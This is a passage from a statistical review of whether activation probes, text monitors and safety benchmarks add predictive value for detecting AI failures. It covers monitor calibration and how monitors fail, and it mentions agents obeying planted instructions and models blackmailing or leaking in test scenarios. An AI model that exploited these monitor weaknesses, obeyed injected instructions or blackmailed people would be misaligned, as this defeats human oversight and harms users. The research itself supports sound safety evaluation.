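Six families give 2⁶ = 64 arrangements of signs, so the p-value can't fall below 1/64, or 0.016. Suppose the family totals are 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 and −1, which add up to 16. Only the real arrangement and the one with all six positive add up to 16 or more, so the p-value is 2/64, or 0.031.

With six families, the p-value of a two-sided test can't be lower than 2/64, or about 0.031. The test rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level only if all six totals have the same sign. *Combining Clusters for the Approximate Randomization Test* (2025) analyses this case. With five families, the minimum is 0.0625, so no result can be significant at that level. A developer that tests 20 candidate signals with Bonferroni's correction needs p-values of 0.0025 or less, which requires at least nine families even if the tests are one-sided.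 Testing more models in each family makes the totals more precise but doesn't lower the minimum p-value.

### Simpler designs for few groups

Small samples also make it harder to measure the uncertainty in the scores that go into the table. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) criticise the usual confidence interval, the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT). In their simulations with 100 independent questions, this interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time instead of 95%, and it did so less often with smaller samples. If a model has no failures in 20 answers, the interval for its failure rate runs from 0% to 0%. Two better intervals, Wilson's and a Bayesian one with a uniform prior, both extend to about 16%.

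Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions in groups. Clustered standard errors, the usual correction, still gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples. Only a Bayesian model with group effects had the right coverage at every sample size. This was almost guaranteed, because the simulation drew the true rates from the same distributions the model used as priors. In other simulations where the distributions didn't match, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than those based on the central limit theorem.

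Resampling whole groups doesn't solve the problem when there are few groups. In Qiu's data, intervals from this method contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two repositories, and never with only one repository. Widening the ordinary intervals with a ρ estimated from other questions or earlier systems brought coverage to 93–98% for average success rates. A developer with few families should likewise use earlier evaluations to estimate how alike siblings are.

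The package in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases. A table of 24 models from only six families would still pass that limit.

A developer with so few groups should estimate as few parameters as possible. In a regression on 24 independent models, 12 columns of random numbers would have an average in-sample R² of 12/23, or 0.52. The developer should combine the battery of existing evaluations into one score using a formula fixed in advance, such as an equal-weight average or weights from an earlier generation of models. The signal also needs to be a single number, with its layer and threshold chosen on other data. The regression then has only two slopes to estimate, although a poor formula would weaken the baseline.

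Strong shrinkage helps with the slopes that remain. Suppose the signal's estimated coefficient is 0.4 with a standard error of 0.3, and earlier signals suggest that true coefficients are usually within 0.2 of zero. Treating this as a normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.2 gives an estimate of

0.4 × 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.12

with a standard deviation of 0.17. Ridge regression with a suitable fixed penalty gives the same estimate. Choosing the penalty from earlier studies avoids having to tune it on five families.

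A *Bayesian hierarchical model* extends this to the families. For model i in family j, it could be

outcome = a + uⱼ + b·battery + (c + vⱼ)·signal + error

Here uⱼ is the family's own tendency to fail, and vⱼ is how much the signal's effect in that family differs from the average effect, c. The uⱼ come from one common distribution and the vⱼ from another, so the model shrinks its estimates for families with little data towards the overall average. The spread of the vⱼ shows how far the signal's effect in a new family might be from c. If the outcome is a count of failures, a binomial version can separate the noise from having few prompts from real differences between models. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses this kind of model for evaluations with few trials, and also for prompt templates.

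With so few families, ordinary fitting methods can wrongly estimate the variance between them as exactly zero, and so treat members of the same family as unrelated. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) switched to a Bayesian fit to avoid overconfidence from such estimates. But six families contain little information about how much families vary, so the prior for that variation will strongly affect the result. The analyst should repeat the analysis with several reasonable priors. If the probability that the signal helps in a new family is 60% under one prior and 90% under another, the developer needs data from more families.

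## Do activation probes add to text monitors and confidence scores?

Small samples are less of a problem when each row is an interaction, as in most research on activation probes, because a developer can collect thousands of rows from a single model. A developer that wants to try a probe will often already have a text monitor (a classifier or language model that judges only the visible text), or at least a record of the model's confidence in each answer. Most studies compare a probe with these signals, and only a few combine them.

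### Adding one kind of probe to others

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) devised the "quiver of arrows" test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. The quiver is the set of methods an analyst already has, and the new method is an extra arrow. For each dataset, the analyst picks the method with the highest AUROC on validation data and records its AUROC on separate test data. The analyst does this once without the new method and once with it, and the difference in test AUROC is the new method's contribution.

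One study tested whether probes based on sparse autoencoders improve on five other ways to build a classifier from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. Sparse autoencoders are networks that re-express a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each of 113 classification tasks, the study selected the method with the best validation score. The new probe had the best score in 14 tasks, and including it slightly lowered the average test AUROC. Adding a method can reduce performance because noisy validation scores sometimes favour the worse method. The new probe also didn't help on average when training data were scarce or the classes unbalanced.

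Every method in the quiver was a probe, so these results don't show whether probes add anything to a text monitor. The test also selects one method instead of combining several. If a signal catches far fewer failures than the battery but finds some that the battery missed, the analyst would pick the battery every time and measure a contribution of zero. A gain in the quiver test is therefore good evidence that a new method is useful, but a method that shows no gain might still improve results when combined with the others.

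### Probes against confidence

*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) asked seven open models 500 trivia questions and tried to predict which answers were wrong. It compared a probe with confidence, measured as the probability each model gave to its own answer, adjusted for length. Confidence had the higher AUROC in all five models with at least 410 million parameters, and the probe was ahead in the two smaller ones. The gap was widest for Pythia-6.9B, where confidence reached 0.761 and the probe 0.660. (The article's text gives this gap as 0.157, but the AUROCs in its table differ by 0.101.) The probe had the advantage of being scored at its best layer and position, but it read no further than the fourth token (a word or part of one), while confidence used the whole answer.

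Roy and colleagues didn't combine the two, so their result doesn't settle whether the probe adds predictive value. To see what is possible, suppose that both scores are normally distributed among right answers and among wrong ones, with the same spread in each group. An AUROC of A then means that the two groups' averages are d = √2·Φ⁻¹(A) standard deviations apart, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For Pythia-6.9B, d₁ is 1.00 for confidence and d₂ is 0.58 for the probe. The best linear combination separates the groups by

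d = √[(d₁² + d₂² − 2·r·d₁·d₂) / (1 − r²)]

where r is the correlation between the two scores within each group. If r is zero, the combination has an AUROC of 0.794, a gain of 0.033 over confidence alone. If r is 0.5, the gain is only 0.001. A probe that loses by 0.10 could therefore add something worthwhile or almost nothing, depending on a correlation that a head-to-head comparison doesn't measure.

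A probe can also run before the model writes anything, when there is no finished answer to measure confidence in. At that point, the probe's AUROC was 0.663 for Pythia-1.4B and 0.630 for Qwen2.5-7B. A developer that wants to stop bad answers before the model starts writing them should test the probe against other signals available then, such as a classifier that reads the prompt.

### Combining probes with confidence or a model's verdict

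Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) combined the two kinds of signal in *Confidence Without Cause*. They wrote families of four physics problems that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of the laboratory. A family counted as sensitive if changing the detail cut the probability that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave to the correct answer by at least 39%. Each family was one row of data, and 70 of the 135 families in the test were sensitive.

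The baseline was a regression on nine measurements that need no activations, including prompt length and the model's entropy (how widely it spreads its probability over possible next tokens). Adding hidden states raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772. The 95% interval for this gain of 0.067 runs from −0.001 to 0.137, so the data are compatible with no gain and with one about twice the estimate.

The baseline was also weaker than it needed to be. A classifier that used only entropy reached an AUROC of 0.727, so the baseline's other measurements seem to have made predictions worse, probably through overfitting. Compared with entropy alone, the gain shrinks to 0.045. The combination with hidden states had the higher AUROC, but at a threshold that flags 10% of the stable families, it caught 20 of the 70 sensitive ones, while entropy alone caught 25.

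The usual comparison would not have shown this. The probe alone reached 0.760, which is 0.11 more than a classifier that read the words of the prompt but only 0.033 more than entropy (interval −0.074 to 0.141). These figures slightly favor the probe, because Mishra and colleagues chose the best of 28 layers on the same families they used to evaluate it.

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, combined a probe with the model's own verdict. They gave a version of GPT-4o a passage and asked a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether it contained harassment. They measured the verdict by how much more likely the model was to answer yes than no, and trained the probe on the model's activations at the end of the question. This "prompted" probe did better than one trained on the passage without the question, especially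 with few training examples.

A second classifier then took both scores as inputs and did about as well as the better score alone. The overlap between the scores isn't surprising, since both come from the same model reading the same question, a few layers apart. The harassment test had only 522 passages, so a small gain could easily have gone unnoticed. If Tillman and Mossing trained both stages on the same passages, the second classifier will also have given the probe too much weight, which is the problem pre-validation was designed to solve.

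Li and colleagues' hidden states likewise added very little in one of their two tasks, though somewhat more in the other.

### Saving money with a cascade

A probe can also be used to select cases for a monitor that needs more compute. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations that might lead to serious harm. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe on its own caught 43% of these conversations, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%. But the probe needed only about a millionth of the compute, because it reuses activations that the model computes anyway.

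They then built a cascade in which the probe scores every conversation, and a language model also scores those with middling probe scores. The final score for those conversations is the average of the two scores. Many such cascades had a higher AUROC than either the probe or the language model alone, even when the language model was small and did worse than the probe. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the two methods hold complementary information. That may be right, but averaging two noisy measurements of the same thing would also raise the AUROC, just as lengthening an evaluation does.

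*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's test of a similar system on requests to help with cyberattacks. It uses a weighted error rate in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a text monitor, had an error of 2.04%, and the selected probe had 2.64%. The paper states that another probe outperforms all the language models, but its table lists that probe's error as 2.50%, which is higher than Flash's. When the selected probe handled the clear cases and passed 8% of requests to Flash, the error was lower than for either alone. A combination of this kind that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash also had a lower error than Flash.

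The error bars in this comparison are wide and mostly overlap. Kramár and colleagues also drew the cost-error curve by trying many thresholds on the test data, so its lowest point is probably too low. The evidence that the probe makes Flash more accurate is therefore weak, but the evidence that it makes monitoring much cheaper is strong. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini.

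### How much is already in the text?

A probe may succeed by picking up wording that any text classifier could find. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tests this for sycophantic answers, which tell users what they want to hear, by comparing activation probes with a simple classifier that counts words and gives rare ones more weight. For Gemma 3 12B, the word-count classifier reached AUROCs of 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on matters of opinion, only 0.01 to 0.03 below the probes. For Llama 3.1 8B, it reached 0.88 and 0.84, which was 0.03 to 0.08 below the probes.

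The gap can be much larger. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) used probes to find unsafe items that a safety classifier had missed. In six combinations of classifier and dataset, a probe on the classifier's internal state caught 29% to 81% of these items, while a regression on short word sequences caught 7% to 56%. The probe led by more than 21 percentage points in all six. Both studies compared the signals directly, so neither measured what the probe adds to the text classifier.

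The text classifier also needs access to as much of the text as the probe has. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that before the model reasoned, probes were only modestly better than a classifier trained on the prompt, but after it reasoned they were far better. By then the probe could draw on the reasoning, while the classifier still had only the prompt. This shows that the reasoning helps to predict the decision, but a classifier given the reasoning too might have done just as well.

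Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, sets a limit on what any probe can add. Let O be everything the model has read and written so far. For a fixed model, the activations are a function of O, A = f(O), and anyone with the text and the model's weights could recompute them. Once O is known, A therefore reveals nothing more about the outcome Y, which in the notation of information theory is

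I(Y; A | O) = 0

The activations A are a function f(O) of the text O, so any rule h(A) for raising an alarm can be written as h(f(O)), which uses only the text. An ideal text monitor would therefore gain nothing from a probe.

Real text monitors are far from ideal. A word-count classifier can't work out what a model with billions of parameters would compute from a passage, whereas a probe reads the result of that computation without repeating it. Probes can therefore improve a limited text monitor, but the gain depends on the monitor. A gain is not evidence that the activations contain information missing from the text, unless the monitor sees less than the model does. If the system prompt or the reasoning is hidden from the monitor, for instance, the activations may hold information that its text lacks.

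In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested how much monitors gain from reading the original activations. Models judged who was in the wrong in anecdotes from online forums, after a user had hinted at an answer. The monitors had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. One monitor read the model's activations from the original conversation. Others read the same model's activations after it reprocessed the text in another format or with an extra system prompt.

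Using the original computations gave the highest average AUROC for all four models, but beat the best alternative by at most 0.014. Rereading the exact text gave AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.97, while rereading a paraphrase gave 0.87 to 0.91, so the wording mattered far more than access to the original run. These monitors were small trainable additions to the model, which are more powerful than ordinary probes.

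A simple confidence score, the gap between the log-probabilities of the two permitted answers, reached an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96. Its AUROC was up to 0.275 lower on anecdotes for which a paraphrase would have changed the outcome than on the rest. The monitor of the original computations did best on these anecdotes. This suggests that it would add predictive value to the confidence score, but Oldfield and colleagues didn't combine the two.

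### Gains over a text monitor with the same information

Gao did combine them, in four settings where the text baseline received everything the model had received up to the moment of prediction. The first uses McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes inputs, with a word-based baseline. The second is predicting whether Llama 3.2 3B will refuse a request. The third, from the AgentDojo benchmark, is predicting whether an agent will follow instructions that an attacker has planted in data the agent retrieves. The fourth is predicting whether an agent will fail at a task in a web browser. In the last three, the text baseline also included three forecasts by a 14-billion-parameter language model.

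The detection rates below are for thresholds meant to keep false alarms to 5% of safe cases.

| Setting | AUROC, text | AUROC, text and activations | Detection rate, text | Detection rate, text and activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 0.940 | 0.957 | 38% | 64% |
| Refusals | 0.899 | 0.935 | 61% | 72% |
| Planted instructions | 0.786 | 0.799 | 5% | 3% |
| Browser tasks | 0.850 | 0.871 | – | – |

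Activations clearly improved detection in the first two settings, by 26 percentage points for high-stakes inputs (95% interval 15 to 43) and 11 points for refusals (8 to 14). At the 10% setting, the gains were 8 points (−2 to 22) for high-stakes inputs and 4 points (1 to 7) for refusals. About a fifth of the refusal test requests had also appeared in the training data. Without them, the refusal gains were 8 and 3 points, with both intervals still above zero.

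Adding activations to the text baseline didn't help detect planted instructions. The combination caught one case fewer than text alone at the 5% setting and exactly the same cases at the 10% setting. Before the test, Gao had already seen a lower out-of-fold AUROC for the combination (0.888) than for text (0.902), but ran the test as planned. For browser tasks, the AUROC gain was 0.021, with an interval that included zero (−0.010 to 0.057).

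The gain was largest in the setting with the weakest text baseline, as expected from the information limit. But the four settings also differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't prove that the weak baseline was the reason.

The comparison also leaves out the time and compute each method needs. Recording the activations caused no measurable delay for a single request, while the baseline's forecasts needed a second, larger language model. For planted instructions, the probe alone had an AUROC of 0.803, slightly above the text baseline's 0.786. A probe that adds no predictive value could therefore still replace a monitor that needs more compute.

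### From a score to an alarm

The AgentDojo test shows that a probe can have a high AUROC and still miss most unsafe cases. Gao's agent attempted each case ten times. A secondary probe, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 for telling unsafe attempts from safe ones. Of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt, it caught none at the 5% setting and four at the 10% setting.

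The two results are compatible. Suppose 8% of safe attempts score higher than every unsafe attempt and the other 92% score lower than all of them. The AUROC is then 0.92, but any threshold that flags less than 8% of safe attempts catches no unsafe ones. Gao set the 5% threshold at the second-highest score from 100 safe calibration cases, so two unusually high scores were enough to make it too high to catch unsafe attempts. The text baseline and the main probe caught only two cases each, so the problem wasn't specific to this probe.

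Part of the difficulty comes from counting false alarms by case instead of by attempt. If each of n safe attempts has a probability p of raising a false alarm, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 5%, this probability is 23% for five attempts, 40% for ten and 64% for 20. The same applies to a monitor that checks every step of a long task. If the alarms always occur together, the probability stays at 5%, and if they never do, it can be as high as n·p. Keeping the rate for a task at 5% over ten independent steps would require a rate of about 0.5% per step. Even a good probe may detect few failures at such a strict threshold.

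A developer also needs enough safe cases to set the threshold. Suppose it uses the highest score among m independent safe cases. The false-alarm rate will exceed 5% only if all m happen to score below the level that 5% of safe cases exceed, which has a probability of 0.95ᵐ. For 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5%, this has to be 0.05 or less, so

m ≥ log(0.05) / log(0.95) = 58.4

The developer needs at least 59 safe cases, compared with 29 for a 10% limit and 299 for a 1% limit. Ten attempts at one task, or ten rewordings of one prompt, don't count as ten independent cases. Gao had only 23 safe groups of browser tasks for calibration, which was too few for either setting. The table has dashes there because Gao set no threshold.

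Using the minimum of 59 calibration cases limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the monitor will catch anything, because the threshold has to be the highest safe score, however extreme that is. More cases allow a lower threshold. With 69 calibration cases for high-stakes inputs, the threshold was so high that under 1% of safe test inputs triggered an alarm. A larger calibration set would probably have raised the detection rate.

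The guarantee also holds only if later cases resemble the calibration cases. The AgentDojo test used different tasks from the calibration set, and thresholds meant to give a 10% false alarm rate gave 19% for the main probe (14 of 75 safe cases) and 20% for each of the other two monitors. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of so many false alarms from the main probe would have been about 0.2%.

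Training a probe for its AUROC may not give the best alarm either. In an exploratory analysis of refusals, Gao trained the probe to rank cases well only at false-alarm rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% setting rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. However, Gao had already seen the test results by then, and a version designed for the 5% setting cut detection from 72% to 57%. The analysis therefore supports trying such training, but not yet relying on it.

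### After the model changes

A text monitor can read the output of any model, but a probe depends on one particular model's internal representations. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and prompts that a model should refuse. Duan then updated the models and ran the old probes on them.

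| Update | Median change in AUROC | Share of probes that lost at least 0.05 | Share that fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (storing numbers with fewer digits) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1% to 3% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with a small add-on (LoRA) | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| The same, on a quantised model (QLoRA) | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Probes for personal information were the most fragile. Over all the updates, 57% of them lost at least 0.05 in AUROC, compared with 8% of probes for prompts the model should refuse. AUROC understates the damage at strict thresholds. The median probe for harmful requests lost only 0.024 in AUROC, but its detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points.

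The percentages are less certain than a total of 2,520 results might suggest, because the results come from two models, four types of probe and at most 12 updates per model. Many come from the same probe retrained on slightly different samples, or from the same fine-tuning applied in two ways. The 43% figure is a sign that fine-tuning is risky, but it isn't a forecast for a developer's own update.

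When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they typically regained 98% of the lost performance, so the information was still there in a different form. Another repair needs no labelled data. The developer runs the old and new models on the same prompts, learns a mapping from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it. The criterion was lenient, since a probe counted as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUROC or returned to above 0.70, but the probes for personal information and harmful requests returned to about their original level.

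Duan tested the probes alone, so it is still unknown how much of their *added* value remains after an update. The median loss of 0.037 after fine-tuning is about as large as the entire gain in AUROC from adding activations to Gao's text baseline for refusals. The combination might lose less than the probe, because the text monitor still works. But a regression fitted before the update would still give the probe its old weight, so a badly degraded probe could make the combination worse than the text monitor alone. A developer should therefore retest the combination and set a new alarm threshold after each fine-tuning. A new base model may have layers that differ in number and size from the old one's, so the developer may have to train a new probe and measure its added value from the start.

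## Does a new evaluation add to an existing battery when whole models are compared?

A developer choosing between models needs a table with one row per model and one column per evaluation. Such tables are small, but leaderboards now cover enough models to try parts of the method. Zhu (2026) made the closest attempt in *One Capability or Many?*, using scores from Artificial Analysis, which tests models from many developers under the same conditions. Each row is a base model at one reasoning setting, and 96 of these configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Zhu was interested in four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work such as handling bank customers' requests. None of the twelve is a safety benchmark, but the procedure would be the same for safety scores.

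### One index or three factors

Zhu withheld each economic benchmark in turn, treated it as the outcome and predicted it from the other eleven. The simplest summary of those eleven is their average. *Factor analysis* gives a richer one by explaining the correlations between scores with a few hidden traits. It models a row of scores z as

z = Λf + ε

where f holds the model's values on the hidden factors, Λ holds the loadings (how strongly each benchmark depends on each factor), and ε is the part of each score that no other benchmark shares. Zhu used three factors.

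The analysis used nested cross-validation with five outer and five inner folds, and Zhu refitted the factors on the training rows of each outer fold. These are the out-of-fold results for the four economic benchmarks, using the best learning method for each set of predictors:

| Predictors | R² |
|---|---|
| Release timing and model scale | 0.459 |
| Average of the other benchmarks | 0.771 |
| First factor only | 0.110 |
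| Three factors | 0.808 |
| Three factors, plus facts about the model such as its release date | 0.800 |

With ridge regression, the three factors reduced the squared error by 0.037 compared with the average (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). The outcomes are standardized, so this is also the gain in R². Predictions clearly improved for three of the four benchmarks, but the interval for the fourth, the tool-use test τ²-Bench, included zero.

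Both summaries come from the same eleven scores, so comparing them doesn't test whether a new evaluation adds information. Zhu notes that testing this for an economic benchmark would require withholding all four at once or finding an outcome outside the leaderboard. But the result does show that a single index is a weak baseline. A developer that reduced its battery to an average could credit a new evaluation with information that was already in the old scores. Three factors also beat the average for the other eight benchmarks, by a mean of 0.048, so the loss isn't limited to economic benchmarks.

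### How far to trust the gain

Some of the 96 configurations are the same base model at different settings, so a model could appear in both the training rows and the test fold. Zhu repeated the analysis with one row per base model and got almost the same gain, 0.038 (0.020 to 0.056). This is only limited reassurance, because the check removed just seven rows and still left successive models from the same developer in both the training rows and the test fold. Holding out whole model families would have been a stricter test.

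The choice of three factors is also open to question, because no rule gave that number. *Parallel analysis*, the rule Zhu had chosen in advance, keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variance than the corresponding factor in random data. Eigenvalues measure this variance and add up to 12 for twelve standardised scores. The largest eigenvalue was 9.53, far above the 1.79 that random data would rarely exceed, but the second was 0.91, below its limit of 1.57, so the rule kept one factor. Another criterion, which weighs fit against the number of parameters, indicated four.

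That doesn't explain the gain, because every number of factors that Zhu tried beat the average:

| Number of factors | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 0.037 |
| 4 | 0.058 |
| 5 | 0.059 |

The gain grows as the summary keeps more of the original detail, so a ridge regression with a separate coefficient for each of the eleven scores might do at least as well. That regression would be the natural baseline for a new evaluation, but Zhu's comparison didn't include one.

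Parallel analysis may find only one factor in a battery even when a new evaluation would improve prediction. It tests whether several benchmarks share a second trait, but a new evaluation may be useful because of what it alone measures, which factor analysis puts in ε. If a benchmark has a loading of 0.9 on a general factor, that factor accounts for 81% of its variance, and the other 19% could still contain what predicts a certain failure. A developer shouldn't drop an evaluation just because the battery seems to have only one factor.

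The choice of learning method had a much larger effect. The elastic net, which combines the ridge and lasso penalties, gave nearly the same gain as ridge (0.036). With tree-based methods, three factors did far worse than the average, raising the squared error by 0.23 for a random forest, which roughly doubled it, and by 0.18 for gradient boosting. Zhu's plan hadn't specified a method, and Zhu emphasised ridge because it had the lowest error with both summaries.

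The reversal may be due more to the form of the factor scores than to the benchmarks. The factors are strongly correlated, and each score that Zhu used for prediction measures roughly what remains of a factor after subtracting what the other factors predict. General ability then shows up only in a combination of all three scores. Ridge can add the scores, but a tree splits on one score at a time and would need many more than 96 rows to approximate a sum. This would also explain why the first factor alone had an R² of only 0.11, when a factor that represented general ability should predict nearly as well as the average. Running the trees on the ordinary factor scores would show whether this explanation is right.

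The interval of 0.019 to 0.055 is probably too narrow. Zhu used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws rows at random with replacement, recalculates the average difference in squared error, and takes the middle 95% of the results. The predictions stay fixed throughout, so the interval doesn't account for how much they would change with a different sample. The simple interval of Bayle and colleagues has the same weakness, and it can fail when two models make similar predictions.

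In a permutation test that shuffles residuals, the analyst would have to move configurations of the same base model together and repeat the fitting for every shuffle. But the factors depend only on the predictors, so with fixed folds the analyst would need to fit them only once.

### Release date and capability belong in the baseline

In Zhu's first row of results, which uses no evaluation scores, timing and scale accounted for 46% of the variance in the economic benchmarks. The first factor in Zhu's main factor analysis also had a correlation of about 0.71 with release date (R² = 0.505). Two scores that each had that correlation with release date, but were otherwise unrelated, would correlate with each other at about 0.5. If newer models also fail less often, almost any score that rises over time will seem to predict safety.

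Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, makes a similar argument about model size. When researchers apply factor analysis to language models, they usually find one dominant factor, and Kearns argues that it largely stands in for the number of parameters. In the alternative that Kearns proposes, size influences each capability directly:

capability = w · log(size) + remainder

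Kearns fitted this to 4,395 open models' scores on 19 kinds of reasoning task, and the dominant factor disappeared. To test how well the estimated capabilities predicted new tasks, Kearns withheld one kind of task at a time, fitted a regression to the weakest 80% of scores on it, and predicted the strongest 20%. The predictions were more accurate than those made with capabilities estimated by a rival method based on principal components. A developer faces a similar problem when it uses data from existing models to predict how a stronger one will behave.

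Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, so release date is the practical substitute for size. Zhu tried to remove the influence of date by regressing every benchmark on it and repeating the factor analysis on the residuals. The first factor's share of the variance that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the interval for this drop, −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points, includes zero. The shares are also unstable. Keeping one row per base model removed only seven rows, yet the first factor's share before adjustment rose from 74.5% to 90.2%.

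Adjusting for date removes real progress along with coincidence, because newer models really are better. This matters if the aim is to understand what a benchmark measures, but much less for prediction, because the developer already knows the date and a new evaluation has to improve on what is known. But the next model's date always lies beyond the range of the data, so a regression that relies heavily on date will be extrapolating.

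General capability needs to be a separate predictor in the regression, and its coefficient can be positive or negative. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) combined two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA, into a capability score for about 20 models released in 2024 and 2025. More capable models completed more customer-service tasks (rank correlation +0.60) but were less likely to avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44).

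These relationships may not last. Wang and colleagues later added 19 models, and the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks was +0.07 among those models, compared with −0.16 among all 40. The interval for the change includes zero, so the relationship may not have weakened. But a baseline fitted to the older models would have predicted worse behavior from every capable new model, perhaps wrongly, and a new evaluation could then appear useful only because it corrected that error.

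The developer's name might also be a useful predictor. Among 33 models from seven companies, the company accounted for roughly a third of the variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks that remained after adjusting for capability, and more than half of the variation in resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Like a column for model family, a column for developer helps only with new models from companies already in the table.

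### Do safety scores add to capability?

Wang and colleagues first asked a different question, whether one safety benchmark for agents (models that carry out tasks using tools) can replace another. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell if records of agents' actions are safe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys instructions planted in the data it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. A fourth benchmark, AgentDojo, had results for only five models.

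The correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm scores was −0.64 across seven models but +0.02 across 18. The first correlation isn't significant even at the 10% level. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18 models, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, about as often as would be expected if the scores were unrelated. But the larger sample doesn't establish that they are unrelated, since leaving out one company's models could move the estimate anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39.

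They then came close to testing whether safety scores add predictive value, using capability as the only baseline. They ranked the models on each measure, regressed the safety score ranks and the outcome ranks on capability, and correlated the two sets of residuals. They computed p-values by shuffling the outcome residuals 99,999 times. The first row below gives capability's correlations with the outcomes, and the other rows give the safety scores' correlations with the outcomes after adjusting for capability.

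| Score | Completing tasks | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge (share of safe records judged safe) | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

Only the last figure was significant, with a p-value of 0.0005. It would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all nine tests, although Wang and colleagues make no such claim, because they added the outcomes one after another. Resampling whole companies gave an interval of 0.17 to 0.97. The other eight results are inconclusive, because with 18 models the test could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more.

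Squaring 0.72 suggests that AgentHarm accounts for about half of the variation in jailbreak resistance that capability doesn't explain. This figure is in-sample, so it would probably be lower for new models. The result is unsurprising, since both tests measure whether a model helps with harmful requests. OpenAI models graded both tests, which could have raised the correlation, but it was still 0.67 when a Gemini model graded refusals in the AgentHarm answers instead.

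Two models had no usable AgentHarm score. The correlation stayed between 0.46 and 0.78 whatever scores Wang and colleagues gave them, but under some assumptions the interval from resampling companies included zero.

The main limitation is the baseline. AgentHarm added a lot of predictive value to two knowledge tests, but a developer would normally already have other safety scores, including some for harmful requests. The comparison doesn't establish whether AgentHarm would add anything to those scores or predict failures after release.

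How a benchmark is scored can matter as much as what it contains. R-Judge's official measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, where 52.7% of records are unsafe, labelling every record unsafe gives an F1 score of 0.690. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested, even though all five distinguished between safe and unsafe records. The correlation between R-Judge and avoiding blackmail and leaks also depended on the measure. Across 18 models, it was +0.41 using the share of safe records judged safe and −0.46 using the share of unsafe records caught, though neither was significant. A developer with enough models can include both shares as separate predictors in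 the regression, but one with few models should choose a single measure in advance.

### Low correlation is not added value

If safety benchmarks measured much the same thing, a new one could rarely add anything. The evidence suggests that they don't. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, estimated each model's ability on eight safety benchmarks from its answers to individual questions. Their formula is

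P(desired answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones.

A factor analysis of these abilities for 134 models gave three factors, which together explain 77% of the variance. A single factor explains only 47% and fits badly. The number of factors is again uncertain, because some criteria favoured two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call one of the three factors *refusal strictness*. Strict models do well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, and badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. The other two factors are truthfulness, which is almost unrelated to strictness, and contextual harm, which correlates with strictness at 0.65.

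These results help show where a new evaluation can add little. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89. If both abilities correlated at 0.6 with some outcome, a battery with only one of them would have an R² of 0.36, and adding the other would raise it by only 0.02.

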